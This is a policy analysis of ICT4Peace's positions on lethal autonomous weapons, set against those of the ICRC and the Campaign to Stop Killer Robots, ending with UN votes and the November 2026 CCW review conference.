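During the March 2019 session, Surber spoke at a side event called "Panel on AI and Civilian, Trans-disciplinary and International Perspectives". According to ICT4Peace, the event was meant to show why civilians from many disciplines should take part in discussions of LAWS and AI ethics. Colonel Bruno Paulus, a military adviser at Germany's disarmament mission in Geneva, gave the opening remarks, and Catherine Chen, a computer science student, moderated. The other speakers were Gunnar König and Dominique Paul, who worked in data science, and Adrian Krüger,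 whose fields were philosophy and computer science. Apart from Paulus, the speakers came from technology and academia.

Surber told them that ICT4Peace wanted to promote "digital human security". Human security is an older UN idea that security policy should protect individual people and not only states, and she applied it to harms from technology in both war and peace. She still cited disinformation and profiling, as she had in 2018, and asked whether people need a human right to true information. She replaced her earlier example of the rationing of care with companies and governments exploiting the data of vulnerable communities, and connected devices that move inside the human body, where hackers might reach them.

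She also argued that weapons categories are converging. Diplomats discuss nuclear, biological, cyber and autonomous weapons separately, but new technologies may combine them, so separate rules could stop working. She proposed permanent international groups of scientific experts for the different weapons areas or technological sectors, to advise diplomats and regularly update one another on how their fields were converging. She opposed bans as a long-term strategy, partly because the technologies also have peaceful uses.

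This was a better plan than the one of 2018, because experts can exchange information without merging two negotiations. They should do so because cyberattacks on autonomous weapons concern both groups. Vignard recounts that a US review of weapons in 2014 found significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack in nearly every system it tested. An enemy might tamper with the data used to train an autonomous weapon, so that it mistakes a civilian object for a military one. If the weapon spends days out of contact, its operators may not notice. In late 2016, the CCW's parties had already called for further consideration of the risks that cyber operations pose to LAWS.

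### What the UN has done since

The UN has widened its discussion since then, mostly outside the CCW. In May 2025 the General Assembly held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, which included countries that are not parties to the convention. In 2026 another resolution won the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). No single country can veto such a resolution, but it isn't binding.

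The Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI, starting in December 2024. They cover military uses beyond weapons that select targets, such as software that advises commanders, but no uses outside the military. A report for the Assembly's eightieth session is closer to Surber's list. In it, the United Nations names border security and counter-terrorism among the uses of AI, and notes that non-state actors are increasingly drawn to the technology.

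In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It resembles the permanent expert groups that Surber proposed in 2019, except that its remit excludes military matters. The panel can therefore examine disinformation or profiling, but it cannot examine how the same technology is used in weapons, which was the main point of her proposal. The UN still discusses cyber weapons in separate talks on cyber security. The expert group's 2026 definition of LAWS does not clearly exclude software, but few cyber operations kill anyone, so most would fall outside it.

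There is no evidence that ICT4Peace influenced any of these decisions. Its proposals resemble some of them, but UNIDIR and Heyns had raised cyber operations and policing earlier, and by 2025 governments had many other reasons to be interested in AI.

Human Rights Watch has published more detailed recent work on policing. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) considered the use of autonomous weapons by police as well as armies, and argued that they would threaten the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly. It proposed a new treaty covering both uses, whereas Surber had suggested leaving police use to the Human Rights Council.

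## How do its positions compare with those of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots?

ICT4Peace agreed with the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that people must keep control over weapons, but it had much less confidence in a treaty. The ICRC has called for one since 2021, with bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. The Campaign began in 2013 by demanding an outright ban and now wants much the same treaty as the ICRC. Surber told the March 2019 panel that bans would not work in the long run. In her note of 4 April, she set out several ways to regulate these weapons but recommended none of them.

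### The Red Cross

In 2018 the ICRC was still mainly asking states for answers. *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, its statement to the expert group that April, urged them to explain what "meaningful" or "effective" human control entails in practice. The ICRC wanted the group to agree on limits to autonomy, but did not ask for a treaty. It was already worried that software which learns from data could make a weapon inherently unpredictable, and it thought ethical objections might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.

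In May 2021 the ICRC proposed new binding rules to address both concerns. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. They would restrict all others, for example by limiting the targets, duration and area of an attack. A ship's missile-defence gun could stay in service under these rules, because it fires at incoming missiles and its crew knows roughly what it will do.

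The ICRC has kept to this position. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper from June, describes that November's review conference as a chance to start negotiating a protocol. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the ICRC's complaint that the expert group's final text merely reaffirmed general principles of IHL. The text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite broad support for one.

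The ban on targeting people is the more contentious of the two. Surber recorded in 2019 that the United States, Britain and Russia had argued that autonomous weapons might sometimes comply with IHL better than soldiers do. If so, the ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". This moral principle will not persuade a government that judges weapons by how many civilians they kill. The ban on unpredictable weapons is easier to defend on either view, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate.

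### The Campaign

When the Campaign started in April 2013, it asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Human Rights Watch coordinated it. By June 2019, when Mary Wareham addressed a consultation in Geneva, the coalition had 112 member organisations in 55 countries. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she presented the ban as a consequence of a duty to keep control, asking states for a treaty that would oblige them to keep force under meaningful human control and "thereby prohibit fully autonomous weapons".

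That November the Campaign published its own treaty outline. It combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control with bans on some systems and rules for using others. The change probably made the proposal harder to evade. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" achieves little if governments define them as narrowly as France did in 2016, whereas a duty to keep control also applies to weapons that armies already own.

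At the expert group's last session, in September 2026, Human Rights Watch supported the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations. It also wanted a ban on systems that target people and explicit references to human rights law, but it told the delegates that these changes "can wait for negotiations".

The Campaign was less patient about the next step. It demanded a one-year deadline for a protocol and called any mandate that aimed lower "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). So the ICRC and the Campaign now agree on most of the content and differ mainly in how forcefully they press for it.

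### What ICT4Peace shared with them

ICT4Peace adopted the ICRC's focus on critical functions, but Surber's 2019 note broadened the term to include detection and tracking. Radars have done both automatically for decades, so her definition makes it harder to say what human control over all the critical functions would require.

The foundation and the ICRC were closer on definitions. The ICRC said in April 2018 that the criterion should be the degree of human control, not a weapon's technological sophistication. It added that delegates need not begin by defining which systems were of concern. Surber had argued two months earlier that a premature definition would hide the human choice to give up control. But the ICRC wanted a broad description of autonomous weapons from the start, so that the talks would cover existing ones. Surber doubted that the expert group should be discussing the larger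 question.

The foundation's clearest link to the Campaign is its notice on the April 2018 session, which refers readers to Human Rights Watch's statement. In the notice, ICT4Peace also noted that 26 countries then supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons "or the use thereof", but it did not endorse one.

It is unclear whether ICT4Peace ever joined the Campaign. The foundation does not mention membership in its accounts of the three sessions it attended, and in a 2019 note Surber treats the Campaign as a separate organisation and cites its website for the list of countries that wanted a ban.

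### Surber's case against bans

At the March 2019 panel, Surber said that bans are "no practicable long-term strategy" for two reasons. The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so criminalising it would also limit its benefits. And somebody will misuse it as long as a person or a state feels insecure or wants to do harm. According to ICT4Peace's summary of her remarks, the answer was to change the wish to harm. She proposed ethical guidelines for each field of research and training for young researchers, with lessons on ethics and individual responsibility perhaps starting in primary school.

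The point about dual use is weak, because a treaty can forbid a use without forbidding the technology. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Surgeons still use lasers, and soldiers use them to measure distances. Similarly, the treaty Wareham described in June 2019 would prohibit weapons that choose targets and use force without meaningful human control, but a company could still sell image-recognition software to hospitals or carmakers.

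Surber's point about insecurity is stronger. Campaigners usually reply that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, which makes even countries outside the treaty reluctant to buy or use it. They often cite anti-personnel mines, which many armies gave up after 1997. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban treaty because they felt threatened. The stigma had lasted more than two decades, but it failed in the countries that felt most exposed. Still, most parties have stayed in the treaty, and a rule is worth having if it works for most countries most of the time.

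Ethics training faces the same difficulty. A frightened government can ignore a guideline more easily than a treaty, and it can hire another engineer if one refuses to build a weapon. A government can also both teach ethics to engineers and sign a treaty.

### The options in the April 2019 note

In her note, written about a week after the panel, Surber was more open to a ban. She described three versions of a binding CCW protocol:

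- a duty to guarantee human control whenever people use force;
- a comprehensive ban on developing and using weapons that lack human control;
- a ban on using such weapons in international wars, which would still let states develop, stockpile and use them at home.

She thought that the comprehensive ban, unlike the other two, might also help to prevent arms races. (The note labels this ban "(a)", but in Surber's own list it is option (b).) The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If states may stockpile a weapon but not use it, each has a reason to build up its own stock in case its rivals break the rule in a crisis.

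Surber's main doubt was about verification. Inspectors could not see from the outside whether a weapon was autonomous, or be sure that soldiers used a built-in option to intervene. An army could also alter the software after an operation. ICT4Peace cited a 2013 paper on this problem by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the Campaign. Gubrud and Altmann also proposed a partial solution, which Surber left out. Armies would keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and inspectors could examine them if they suspected a violation. A determined cheat could still switch off the recorder, so this would work better for investigating particular attacks than for finding hidden programmes. Weak verification is not a decisive objection, since the protocol on blinding lasers has no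 inspection system and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

Surber suggested a political declaration as a way around the difficulty. States could name human control as a guiding principle, set minimum requirements and compare good practice. Some governments saw such a declaration as the final result and others as a step towards a treaty. She thought France, Germany and the EU might base a declaration on the 2018 guiding principles. But a declaration is no easier to verify than a treaty. Breaking a declaration is just less serious, which may be why more states would sign one.

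The Campaign opposed this option. In her June 2019 statement, Wareham called further guiding principles and other measures short of new law "completely insufficient", and she feared that governments would use them to justify more investment in autonomous weapons. That danger is real if governments adopt a declaration instead of a treaty. The United States started a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 countries endorsed, and in November 2026 it still opposed binding rules on LAWS.

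Surber saw weapons reviews as the fallback if states could agree on neither a treaty nor a declaration, but she added that reviews could also supplement either one. This was close to the position of the ICRC, which in 2018 had called better reviews "complementary" to the expert group's work. The ICRC also warned that autonomous weapons are hard to review, particularly because reviewers need standards for how predictable and reliable a system must be.

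The last option was to leave the CCW. Like-minded states could take the subject to the General Assembly, which decides by majority and had produced the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, or negotiate outside the UN, as states had on mines. Two months later, Wareham raised the same option as a threat, saying that willing states would take another path together with the Campaign. Surber expected the leading developers of autonomous weapons to stay out of such a treaty, so an arms race might continue. She also thought a comprehensive ban would very probably push development "into the shadows".

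These two predictions are hard to reconcile. A country that has not joined a treaty can develop the weapon without breaking its rules, so it has no legal reason to hide the work. It might hide it to avoid condemnation, but then the ban would be affecting countries outside it, as the Campaign claims. The fear of secrecy makes more sense for countries that join and then cheat. Armies also already keep much of their targeting software secret without a ban.

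### Her forecast and the General Assembly votes

Surber warned that major powers might obstruct negotiations. She did not rule out that the 28 states then calling for a ban might take the issue elsewhere, though she thought their political will was shrinking. She described these states as arguably of "minor" military significance, which is odd because they included China and Pakistan. China's position was also narrower than the note implies, because it supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them.

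Support for new rules grew instead. The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee, the First Committee. In the committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 on 29 October 2026, when five voted against and nine abstained. The first resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, while the latest is more ambitious and calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS.

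The five states that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. Three of the six powers that Surber had accused of slowing the talks therefore voted no, but Britain, South Korea and Australia did not. The United States had hardened its position, having voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024.

The "instrument" in the 2026 resolution could be non-binding, so a state could vote for the resolution without supporting a treaty. Fewer countries, around 100 according to Reuters, supported binding rules. The Campaign counted 98 in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the review conference. A smaller group, those ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft, grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70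 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). None of these figures is directly comparable with Surber's figure of 28, which counted supporters of a ban.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The main proposals differed over both the kind of text and the time allowed:

| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
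|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, committee chair | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text more easily as technology changes and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven countries thought that states should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion.

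On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, reports that the wording changed from a "protocol" to an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 the text still required the expert group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30.

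The group's task is now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Associated Press also quoted the word "elaborate", and 日本時事新聞 found no reference to negotiating in the adopted document posted by the UN. The document does require the group to recommend a legal form in its 2028 report, including whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group wrote only elements of an instrument, but the recommendation also needs consensus.

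*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling the mandate "a significant step forward". The Campaign called it "watered-down". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it saw a strong signal in the large majority that wanted to negotiate.

Surber was right about the obstruction, but supporters of a treaty were still in the CCW when the conference ended. They had used the General Assembly to pressure it, and even the 2026 resolution called for negotiations in the CCW. Løvold now argues that they will have to pursue binding rules elsewhere. If they do, they will face the problem Surber described in 2019, because the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.
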